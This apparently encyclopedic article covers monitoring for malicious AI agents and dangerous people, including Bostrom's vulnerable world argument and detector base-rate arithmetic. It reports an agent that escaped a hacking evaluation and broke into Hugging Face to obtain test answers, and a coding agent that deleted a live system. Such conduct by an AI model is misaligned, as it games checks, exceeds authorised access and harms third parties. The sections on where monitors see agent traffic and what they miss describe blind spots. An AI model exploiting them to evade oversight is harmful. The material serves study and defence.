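# Network monitoring to detect malicious AI systems and dangerous human actors

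## What is being looked for, and where one can look

Network monitoring means collecting and examining data from communications, computers and online services. Police forces, intelligence agencies and company security teams use it to find people who are planning or committing harm, and researchers now ask whether similar methods can find dangerous AI systems. Proposals for such monitoring differ greatly in whom they would watch and how closely. They are motivated by the same worry, that technology may let a single person or AI system do harm that once took an army or a state.

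*Outsized capability* is the power to cause harm far beyond what a person or group of the same size could once cause. A *dangerous actor* is a person or small group with both the will and the means to cause harm on a large scale. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) takes its main illustration from biology. A few decades ago, only a handful of top scientists could synthesise a new virus. The paper cites an estimate that about 30,000 people now have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. That figure is loose and counts means without will. Presumably nearly all of these people are harmless, but even one exception matters if the possible harm is large enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom calls the few people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He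 argues that stopping them could take far stronger *preventive policing*, which means stopping people before they act rather than punishing them afterwards.

The AI systems of concern here are *AI agents*, which take many steps towards a goal and act on other computer systems, whereas a plain chatbot only converses. An agent works fast, its operator can run many copies of it, and its traffic can look much like that of any other software. Finding a malicious agent is therefore difficult for the same reason as finding a dangerous person. There may be only one among a very large number, and little visible distinguishes it from the rest. A person with bad intentions can also use an agent, and an investigator who finds strange activity on a server may not know at first whether a person or a program is behind it.

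### Four kinds of target

Some dangerous people don't need AI. On 20 March 1995, five members of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo left bags of a vaporising poison on Tokyo subway trains. Hendrycks and colleagues count 13 people killed and 5,800 injured. The attack itself did not use a computer network, so monitoring could have detected it only beforehand and indirectly, through purchases, messages or the cult's membership.

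Other people use AI as a tool. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud computing division, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon's analysts rated the intruder's skill as low to medium. The intruder used commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks, and so reached a number of targets that would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. Where a target had decent defences, though, the intruder mostly failed and moved on.

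A *malicious AI system* is one that somebody has built, used or instructed to do harm. "Malicious" describes the system's use or conduct and doesn't assume malice in the system itself. An early, weak example was ChaosGPT, an agent that its maker built from GPT-4 in 2023 and told to "destroy humanity". It compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets. In November 2026, Google described a more serious example, which it named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains how the system compares widely used software before and after a security fix, infers the flaw from the difference, then writes and launches an attack, with no human involved at any stage.

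The difference between a person using AI and a malicious AI system is one of degree, and depends on how much the person still does once the system is running. Even exploit_agent had a user, since its configuration file included instructions on where to enter access keys. Claims to be "first" in this area also need care. In July, four months before Google's announcement, the security company Sysdig presented a case as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and executed end to end (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). The two claims can both be true if Google's covers only systems that also find the flaws they exploit.

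A *rogue agent* is an AI agent that acts outside what its operator authorised, whether or not anyone meant harm. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Experts disagreed over whether to call it "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked and had simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fair as long as it describes conduct far from what OpenAI intended and does not imply that the model had developed malicious goals. The definition used here is closer to Hobbhahn's view, because it depends on what the operator authorised, which an investigator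 can check, and not on the agent's goals.

Researchers use these terms differently. Hendrycks and colleagues call ChaosGPT a rogue AI that someone created on purpose, but under the definitions here it was a malicious AI system because it did what its maker instructed. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studies how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It treats the human as the threat when a human directs an AI to do harm, and uses "loss of control" for an AI acting outside human direction, which is the only case it studies.

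A human plotter may buy materials, recruit helpers or write about a grievance, any of which can reveal the plot. A rogue agent may have no plotter behind it, in which case a search for suspicious people will find nothing. But the agent's operator may well want it found, which is seldom true of a criminal's accomplices.

### Three meanings of "network"

The word covers at least three different things, and a proposal to "monitor networks" can mean any of them.

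"Network" can mean the links between people, such as who telephones whom, who belongs to the same group, and who sends money to whom. An investigator with one suspect can follow these links to others. "Network" can also mean the cables, routers and servers that carry traffic between computers. The links here are connections between addresses, and an address does not necessarily identify one person. A family may share an address, and an attacker may route everything through a rented server abroad.

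In the newest sense, a network is a set of AI agents dealing with one another. Exploit_agent was a chain of several agents running on different models. In the Hugging Face case, Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* that OpenAI had disclosed that unauthorised message boards used by agents were central to the breach. Watching traffic between machines might show that two programs exchanged data, but somebody has to read the messages to find out what the programs arranged.

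### Where one can watch

A *trace* is any observable sign that an AI system leaves, such as network traffic, payments, code or published conversations. People leave most of these too. Where an AI agent's traces end up depends on how the agent runs. In a common arrangement, which Bollinger and colleagues call hybrid execution, the agent program runs on somebody's own computer and the model that does the reasoning runs on an AI company's servers. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code can work this way.

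Suppose the owner of a laptop sets such an agent to break into a hospital's computers. The program opens files and starts other programs, and the laptop's operating system can record all of it. The agent has to query the model for its next step, so the laptop looks up the AI company's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and then sends an encrypted request. The owner's internet carrier can often log the lookup. It can also log the time and the amount of data, but it cannot read the request. The AI company can read it, and also knows which account sent it and who pays for the account. The laptop acts on the model's answer, and the hospital's server records a login attempt from an address that may belong to a rented machine in another country. The cloud provider that rents out the machine has a customer record for it, but only the laptop's owner can see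 the whole sequence.

| Where | What a watcher there can read | What the watcher misses |
|---|---|---|
| The person's device | Running programs, open connections, files, recent address lookups | Activity on any other machine; an owner with full control can remove the watching software |
| The communications carrier | Who connected to which address, when, and how much data passed | The content of encrypted traffic; reasoning by a model that runs on the device itself |
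| The AI company | Requests and answers, unless a customer has switched logging off; account and payment details | What the user does with an answer; other companies' models; models that people run on their own machines |
| The cloud provider | Who rents which machines, the bills, the load and the traffic | Usually the purpose of the work, which can look like any other customer's |
| The victim's own systems | Login attempts, commands, copied data | Everything before first contact; the person behind the address |
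| The open web | Published conversations with AI systems, public code, leaked keys, incident reports, servers that someone left open | Whatever people and companies keep private |

Software on the device can detect a good deal. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a program that looks for AI agents that employees run without their company's approval. It sends nothing over the network and reads only what Windows already keeps: the lists of running programs and open connections, recent DNS lookups, settings and files. Any one sign is ambiguous, so the program combines several before it reports anything. It is designed to catch even a short home-made script that calls a model. This approach suits an employer who manages the machines, but it does little against a hostile owner, who would not install the program.

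Opinions differ more about the carrier's position. One cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that watching traffic to the companies that run AI models is "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". A frontier model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips to run, according to the director, and few companies operate such clusters at scale, so an agent that depends on a frontier model has to connect to one of them. This reasoning is sound about where the traffic must go, but much weaker as a way of finding danger because, as Bollinger and colleagues concede, so many programmers now use these services that heavy traffic by itself means little.

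It also fails for agents whose operators run the model themselves. Several interviewees doubted that this was a near-term threat because models on consumer hardware reasoned poorly. Five months later, Google found exploit_agent using frontier models together with locally hosted ones. The local models may have run on servers, so the interviewees may have been right about consumer hardware, but an attacker with a few good servers can already do part of the work where no AI company can see it.

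The FortiGate case is the clearest example of what an AI company can see. At one point the intruder gave a commercial AI service the full internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to get further in. No carrier could have read that request. But AWS found that the intruder used at least two AI providers, one mainly for writing tools and planning and another for help when stuck inside a particular network, so each provider could see only part of the activity.

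Amazon learned of the campaign, which did not touch its own cloud, when its analysts found attack plans, stolen data and source code that the intruder had left unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. A more careful intruder would not have exposed most of this material. Bollinger and colleagues sort traces into open, semi-open and closed, and the most informative ones, such as an agent's own logs, cannot be reached without inside access, legal process or physical possession of the machine.

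### Bulk or targeted, content or metadata

*Bulk monitoring* means collecting data on everyone in a population or network and searching it for suspects. *Targeted monitoring* means collecting data on a named person, account or system already under suspicion. A carrier does bulk monitoring when it stores every customer's address lookups and searches them for odd patterns, and targeted monitoring when it records one customer's line under a court order.

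Whether monitoring is bulk or targeted does not depend on the size of the population. Bostrom contrasts ubiquitous surveillance with "more targeted interventions", such as monitoring staff in some types of biological laboratory. Such monitoring is narrow, but it is still bulk monitoring if the laboratory watches all its staff and suspects none of them in particular. An AI company that runs an automatic filter over every conversation is also doing bulk monitoring, even if its employees read only the few conversations that the filter flags.

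Monitoring also differs in what kind of data the watcher takes. *Metadata* is data about a communication, such as who, when and where, without its content. In the hospital example, the carrier has metadata, and the AI company has content as well. Encryption pushes watchers towards metadata because it hides what a message contains but generally leaves addresses and times readable. Either kind of data can be used in either kind of monitoring, so a programme that takes "only metadata" may still cover everybody.

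### Detection, attribution and intervention

*Detection* is noticing that a dangerous actor or system is active. *Attribution* is identifying which person, company or model is behind an observed action. *Intervention* is responding, for example by closing an account, disconnecting a machine, warning a victim or making an arrest.

Success at one of these tasks does not bring success at the others. Hugging Face reported its intrusion the week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its own models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. That attribution was quick, and it involved a company willing to admit responsibility. Google's attribution of exploit_agent rests on Russian-language comments in the code, which are thin evidence because anyone can write comments in Russian. Its researchers named no group or state. The attacks themselves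 can be very short. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes one by a financially motivated actor who used a team of agents.

Some interventions are possible without identifying the attacker. Amazon never publicly identified the FortiGate intruder, but it shared technical details of the campaign with partners so that organisations in several countries could act against it. Preventive policing is more demanding because the police must identify the right person to arrest, not just an internet address, before the harm is done.

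A rogue agent inside an institution may have legitimate access and a known operator. The difficulty is then recognising in time that it is no longer doing its assigned job, rather than working out whose agent it is. Bollinger and colleagues cite an AWS coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 but deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

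## The argument that only universal surveillance would be enough

Most proposals for monitoring target certain places, accounts or suspects. Bostrom's 2019 paper contains the best-known argument that such limited monitoring could not protect against every dangerous technology, and that the police would have to be able to watch everyone. The argument rests on his *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the idea that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and at settling conflicts between states. He defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

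Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

Black balls could be of several kinds. Some would tempt states to strike first, and others would reward billions of people for small acts that add up to ruin. Watching individuals is less central to dealing with those. The case for universal surveillance concerns technologies that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, and it has five premises:

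1. A technology may appear that lets one person or a small group destroy a city, or worse, with knowledge and materials that are easy to get.
2. In any large population a few people, the apocalyptic residual, would use it whatever the cost to themselves.
3. Deterrence, secrecy, control of materials and attempts to change what people want may each help, but none of them works against every such technology.
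4. Preventive policing could work, if the state were able to intercept practically anyone who began to prepare an attack. For that it would have to monitor everybody closely, and every country would have to take part.
5. The technology may arrive with little warning, while the monitoring system would take years to build, so the system has to exist first.

### Whether one person could destroy a city

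In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and no government could have rid the world of glass and batteries. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

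A technology could be harder to use than this and still be a black ball. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could in that time make a germ that kills billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would fall within a few years.

No known technology is this dangerous. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses the term "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the opposite view, that capabilities which make the end of civilisation near-inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He held this view for most of his life without examining it, and now doubts it. One argument for it is that if mass destruction were easy, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen answers that accidents have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of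 matter, whereas a person who understands the science can search for dangerous ones. He also calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about US$50,000 at ordinary electricity prices. The scarcity of particular materials, rather than the cost of energy, has therefore protected cities, and the next weapon may not need scarce materials.

Even a terrible weapon may be bearable if defences improve alongside it. Bostrom accepts this and says that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous to a society that has fire brigades and fire-resistant materials. Cheap vaccines and good masks might similarly make engineered diseases less dangerous.

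In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that defence will keep up in biology or in the protection of critical infrastructure. A germ keeps multiplying while researchers look for a cure. Operators of power grids and water systems can leave known software flaws open for years, because they cannot interrupt the service or because the supplier has gone out of business. Exploit_agent used the same kind of delay when it worked out attacks by studying security fixes. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better, so defenders can narrow the gap in computing if they are willing to pay for it. Biology is harder to defend because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine has to reach almost everyone.

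If defences turn out to be good enough, the technology was never a black ball. This objection therefore applies only to the first of the five premises. Nobody can rule that premise out or soundly estimate its probability.

### How many people would want to

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be more than 8,300 people in a world of roughly 8.3 billion. He reasons that any person picked at random has some small chance of wanting mass destruction, whether from ideology, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough population will contain some who do. He has no survey or count to support the figure.

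The chance could be much smaller than one in a million. Many terrorists want something that mass death would not bring them, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and a government can bargain with at least some of them. People who want destruction for its own sake are presumably rarer. Some probably exist, since both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and, in Bostrom's judgement, would likely have used them. Yet Aum was well resourced, and its subway attack still fell far short of mass destruction. Lack of skill has been a major reason such groups have not done more harm, but it would offer little protection if a technology needed hardly any skill, as the argument assumes.

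The exact number matters more for some weapons than for others. If his estimate is a hundred times too high, about 83 people remain. With one bomb each, they could not destroy several hundred cities, but any one of them could release the germ.

### Why halving the residual would barely lower the risk

One response is to reduce the number of people who want to cause devastation, for example through better mental health care or by drawing people out of extremist movements. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is so small because people know so little about how destructive a future technology could be.

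Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. He treats one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely. Fifteen per cent of the present world population is about 1.25 billion people. If no two attackers kill the same people, the number of attackers needed to reach that total is as follows:

| Deaths per attacker | Attackers needed | Would 8,300 be enough? | Would 4,150 (half)? | Would 83 (1 per cent)? |
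|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1,250 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 million | about 125 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 million | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 billion | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Halving the residual makes no difference in any of the five cases, and removing 99 per cent of it makes a difference in only two. His figure of 5 or 10 per cent also covers weaker technologies, which would take more attackers. He doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let *R* be the number of willing people, and suppose that the number of attackers needed is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Then halving *R* removes a share of the dangerous cases equal to log 2 ÷ log *R*. That is 10 per cent when *R* is 1,000, about 8 per cent when it is 8,300, and 5 per cent when it is a million.

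The calculation measures only the chance of crossing the 15 per cent line, so it understates how much prevention helps. In the first row of the table, 8,300 attackers could kill everyone on Earth and 4,150 could kill half. Both outcomes count as devastation, so the "risk" is the same, even though the smaller number of attackers leaves four billion more people alive.

The same arithmetic applies to the police. A force that stops 99 of every 100 attackers leaves 83 of the original 8,300, and three of the five technologies would still devastate civilisation. Bostrom therefore asks for "extremely high reliability", and a merely good intelligence service would not satisfy him. That standard is also demanding for any real detector, since all detectors make errors.

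### Whether narrower controls would be enough

The other remedies fail for simpler reasons. Deterrence cannot work on people who accept any consequence to themselves. Secrecy fails when somebody leaks the discovery or another scientist makes it independently. A government cannot restrict materials that are already in every home. Stopping all technological development would prevent black balls, but Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself.

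These are arguments against *general* solutions. For each remedy, he can describe a conceivable technology that would defeat it. But the remedies could still work against the technologies people actually invent, most of which may depend on something scarce at some stage. Nuclear weapons, for example, depend on scarce nuclear material. Nielsen quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple for anyone who already had the plutonium. Controls on the material have worked well enough that no terrorist group is believed to have built one.

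In biology, DNA manufacture is the obvious place for a control. Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. The companies could check who their customers are and refuse orders for known pathogens, although a list of known pathogens will not by itself catch a new one. He would also add background checks on staff in some kinds of laboratory. These measures would affect thousands of people and firms, while universal surveillance would affect billions. But he saw two weaknesses in the controls of 2019. Countries did not coordinate them, so a bad actor could look for the laxest one. The rules also concentrated on samples of dangerous organisms, when the greater worry was increasingly information and technology.

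For AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and the authorities would learn of every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there, and satellite images would reveal undeclared sites. The chips could report their approximate location by timing signals from several known points, and could shut down if taken to a forbidden country. The plan is practical because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Tracking every advanced chip is a form of bulk monitoring, but it monitors equipment rather than people's lives.

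Chip tracking does more to keep a terrorist group from training a powerful model than from using one. Running a stolen or openly released model takes far fewer chips than training it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore also want AI companies to guard their models against theft and block malicious requests. They object to the open release of models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. As better methods let the same ability run on less hardware, governments would have to track smaller and more common chips, until they were restricting a product almost as ordinary as batteries.

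Narrower controls therefore work as long as the dangerous ability depends on something scarce. For pathogens and advanced AI, it still does to a useful degree, which is a good reason to try these controls before universal surveillance. They would not stop a black ball made from household goods, which is the case Bostrom's argument depends on.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom describes an imaginary system called the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. Bostrom gives the device a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". It continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote servers, and AI software classifies what the wearer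 is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

If the software finds something suspicious, it passes the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer may speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, and may then send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. The police arrest only those who refuse to stop after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

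Bostrom says that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. This holds for 2026, when covering 8.3 billion people would cost US$1.16 trillion, just under 1 per cent of a world output of very roughly US$120 trillion at market exchange rates. In 2019, with about 7.7 billion people and an output of some US$88 trillion, the share would have been about 1.2 per cent. His claim was true then only if he measured output by purchasing power, which gives a larger total.

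Bostrom gives US$140 as a price at which the system would be affordable and does not estimate its actual cost. It comes to 38 cents a day for the device, transmission, analysis and staff. A single video stream of modest quality, at one megabit per second, produces about 4 terabytes per person per year. Staff costs depend on how often the software raises an alarm. If it flagged each wearer once a month and an officer spent ten minutes on each case, the world would need about 8.3 million full-time officers. One alarm per wearer per day would require about 250 million. Bostrom expects that savings on ordinary crime would more than pay for the system if it "works as advertised".

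Whether it would work is less clear. He says this depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from innocent behaviour. Somebody assembling a bomb in a kitchen might be easy to spot, but a biologist growing a dangerous virus may make the same hand movements as a colleague working on a vaccine.

AI agents would be even harder for such a system to detect. Bostrom argues that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because the tag would capture everything that people type and everything on their screens. That would catch a person who typed a malicious instruction. But an agent running on a server has no keyboard or screen for a camera to film, and a rogue agent may be acting without a human plotter.

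The system would also have to cover every country. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, one state that declined to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom says that such a state would be a delinquent member of the international community, even if it declined because of a constitutional right to privacy. Universal surveillance would therefore require an authority that can make governments comply, and no such authority exists.

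### Why it would have to exist before the danger

Bostrom thinks it could be too late to start building the surveillance once a dangerous technology has appeared. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain soon afterwards how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only days or even hours to respond, while a reliable system would take many years to build. He also does not trust governments to act quickly on a danger that they can see. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, but they achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort. He acknowledges in a note that states did act successfully against damage to the ozone layer.

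He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. But nobody can specify which preparations the classification software should flag until someone has discovered the black ball. Even if the cameras were ready years ahead, the software would still need new instructions within those same few hours or days, and the people who wrote them would have to know the dangerous method.

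The warning may also be longer than a few days. He also says that a new weapon might at first require specialised equipment and expert knowledge, and that it could take several years before an average person could use it. During that time, closer vetting of the experts could lower the risk and give governments time to prepare more lasting measures. Days or hours of warning are his worst case, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

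In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a different way to get the warning. He objects that the urn makes invention look like a lottery, when technologies in fact grow out of one another in ways that experts can study. He wants researchers to map the technologies that could follow from existing ones, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that societies can see the dangerous branches and avoid them. Even an incomplete map would be valuable, but a good map of undiscovered weapons would also help anyone who wanted to build them. Nielsen similarly compares some dangerous ideas to demons in folk tales, which a person can summon just by saying their true names.

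### Whether the watchers would be the greater danger

A surveillance system is a risk even on standby, because a later government could switch it on for its own purposes. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". He concedes that universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government might be worse, because if a bad ideology captured it, no freer country would be left to show that things could be different. In a note, he describes a regime that kills much of its own population, which is possible because an AI police force can put down any resistance. He counts this as one way the world might be vulnerable.

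His argument strictly supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, but the equipment could be used more broadly. A necklace that can detect someone building a bomb can also detect someone organising a strike, and only the instructions to the software and the officers determine which it is used for.

Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. He adds that designers might require several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system, an approach known as structured transparency. The first reply has some force, because governments often extend their powers after attacks. Bostrom himself suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which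 would mean 830,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,300 plotters. But an existing system could also make such a crisis worse, because the frightened government would not have to build one.

Nielsen takes the idea of safer surveillance further by asking whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would guarantee people's liberties at least as well as today's arrangements do and still catch catastrophic threats. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proof where that is possible. With the Stasi and the KGB in mind, he is very reluctant to accept anything like the Panopticon, but he is surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals, considering how much they know. That impression does not replace evidence about abuse, and provably beneficial surveillance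 is so far only a research question.

Ćirković adds that surveillance might create the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, who in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If oppression turns some people against humanity as a whole, a more oppressive state will enlarge the residual and seem to need still more surveillance. The mechanism is believable, but his main illustration is fictional and he does not measure the effect. Bostrom's arithmetic also limits the importance of the effect. If halving the residual lowers the risk of devastation by less than a tenth, doubling it should not raise the risk by much more than that.

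The greater danger is tyranny. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a black ball and universal surveillance would stop nine out of ten. Surveillance would then reduce the risk by 9 percentage points. If it also created a more than 9 per cent chance of a lasting and equally bad tyranny, the world would be better off without it. Nobody has a defensible estimate of either risk. However, many states have used surveillance to oppress their people, and no individual has yet devastated civilisation, so the burden of proof lies with those who would build the system.

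### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable in his sense, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is not. If it is vulnerable, he sees a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and the more probable the vulnerability is, the stronger the reason. He says that other considerations might outweigh this reason, but he mentions the main ones only briefly and does not say whether they do.

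Many people have nevertheless read Bostrom as an advocate of the Panopticon. After he presented the argument at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2019, Oxford's student newspaper, *Cherwell*, ran a report headlined "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor". He told the newspaper that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it identifies two features of the present world order that would leave it exposed to a black ball, and what a general ability to cope would require. He also spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

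His own wording contributed to the misunderstanding. The policy summary at the start of the paper says that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some scenarios the system would have to be in place before the invention. A reader who stops there could easily think he is recommending such a system rather than stating what would be necessary.

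His practical advice is much more modest. He would start with the fields where a black ball seems most likely, especially biotechnology. Governments could track important materials and equipment, make suppliers check their customers, vet the staff of some laboratories and protect whistleblowers. Funders could favour protective work, such as monitoring disease outbreaks, over research that might make an attack easier. He warns that these measures would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

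## Why rare dangerous people are hard to pick out

Even Bostrom's modest measures, such as vetting laboratory staff, require somebody to decide who deserves a closer look. If a state watched its whole population, software would have to make most of those decisions, and it would sometimes flag harmless people and miss dangerous ones. Because dangerous people are so rare, even a detector with a very low error rate can be wrong about almost everyone it flags.

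### False alarms

Three numbers determine how reliable a flag is. The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of the population that is dangerous. The *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of dangerous people the detector flags. The *false positive rate*, *f*, is the share of harmless people it flags.

In a population of *N* people, *N·p* are dangerous, and the detector flags *s·N·p* of them. The other *N*·(1 − *p*) are harmless, and it flags *f·N*·(1 − *p*) of those. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are truly dangerous. *N* cancels out of the division, which leaves:

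precision = *s·p* ÷ (*s·p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

If one person in a million is dangerous, as Bostrom thinks plausible, a population of 100 million contains 100 dangerous people. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless people would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Although it would classify 99.9 per cent of the population correctly, only about one in 1,100 of the people it flagged would be dangerous, a precision of 0.09 per cent.

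Even Bostrom's ratio of a hundred innocent prisoners for every plotter would require a much better detector. He also mentions a policy with roughly the same standard, which would lock up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. To meet this standard, a detector that catches 90 plotters could flag at most 9,000 innocent people, a false positive rate of about 1 in 11,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, a tester would have to run the detector on about 33,000 harmless people without a single false alarm.

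The false-positive rate also has to cover the whole period of monitoring. If the detector checked everyone daily, with an independent 0.1 per cent chance each time of wrongly flagging a harmless person, it would flag 31 per cent of harmless people at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, so the share would be lower, but the number of false alarms per day would be the same.

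### Missed plotters

The detector in the example also misses ten of the 100 plotters. A better one might catch each plotter with a probability of 99 per cent. If its misses are independent, it would still have only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of catching all 100. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching them all, it could miss no more than about one plotter in 10,000.

A detector's misses may not be independent, because plotters who learn the same trick for avoiding detection will tend to succeed or fail together. This correlation makes it more likely that the detector catches every plotter, but also more likely that it misses many at once.

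Missed plotters and false alarms are hard to reduce together. Most detectors give each person a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more plotters but also flags more innocent people. A government that fears even a single release of a deadly germ would want a very low threshold, so it would have to handle a very large number of false alarms.

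Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, measures a detector's quality by its *likelihood ratio*, *s* divided by *f*. He applies it to the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. If 3 per cent of defendants do so, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 for its flags to be right half the time. According to published evidence, the existing tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. The imaginary detector above has a ratio of 900, far better than these. With a base rate of one in a million, it would need a ratio of 10,000 to flag one plotter for every hundred innocent people, and about a million to be right half the time. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores to give more realistic probabilities cannot raise the ratio, because everyone stays in the same order.

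### What improves the odds

Several weak tests in succession can do what one test cannot. Suppose an analyst reviews everyone whom the software flags, and investigators then look closely at those who still seem suspicious. The error rates here are invented:

| Stage | Plotters it catches | Innocent people it wrongly flags | Plotters remaining | Innocent people remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
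| Software filter | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Analyst's review | 90% | 1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Investigation | 90% | 1% | 73 | 10 | 88% |

Precision rises from almost nothing to 88 per cent, but each stage misses some plotters, and 27 of the original 100 escape. The calculation also assumes that each stage uses new evidence. If the software flags a novelist for researching explosives, an analyst who reads the same search history may well make the same mistake.

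A tip from a relative or colleague often brings new evidence, because people who know a plotter may have seen things that no database contains. But police still have to recognise which tips matter. Lowrance and Pfaff, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Disrupt Terrorist Operations*, recount that neighbours in Manchester alerted police to a young man who spoke in support of suicide bombing and who later killed 22 people at an arena. There can also be a great many warnings. Riedman, who tested six language models on fictitious school-shooting scenarios based on real threats, estimates that US schools receive about 100,000 threats a year.

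Searching a narrower population helps if dangerous people are more common in it. Suppose ten of the 100 plotters belong to a group of 100,000 people with access to dangerous materials. The original detector would flag nine of them and about 100 innocent people, a precision of 8 per cent. But searching only this group would miss the 90 plotters outside it. If the group had the same base rate as everyone else, there would be fewer false alarms, but each flag would be no more reliable.

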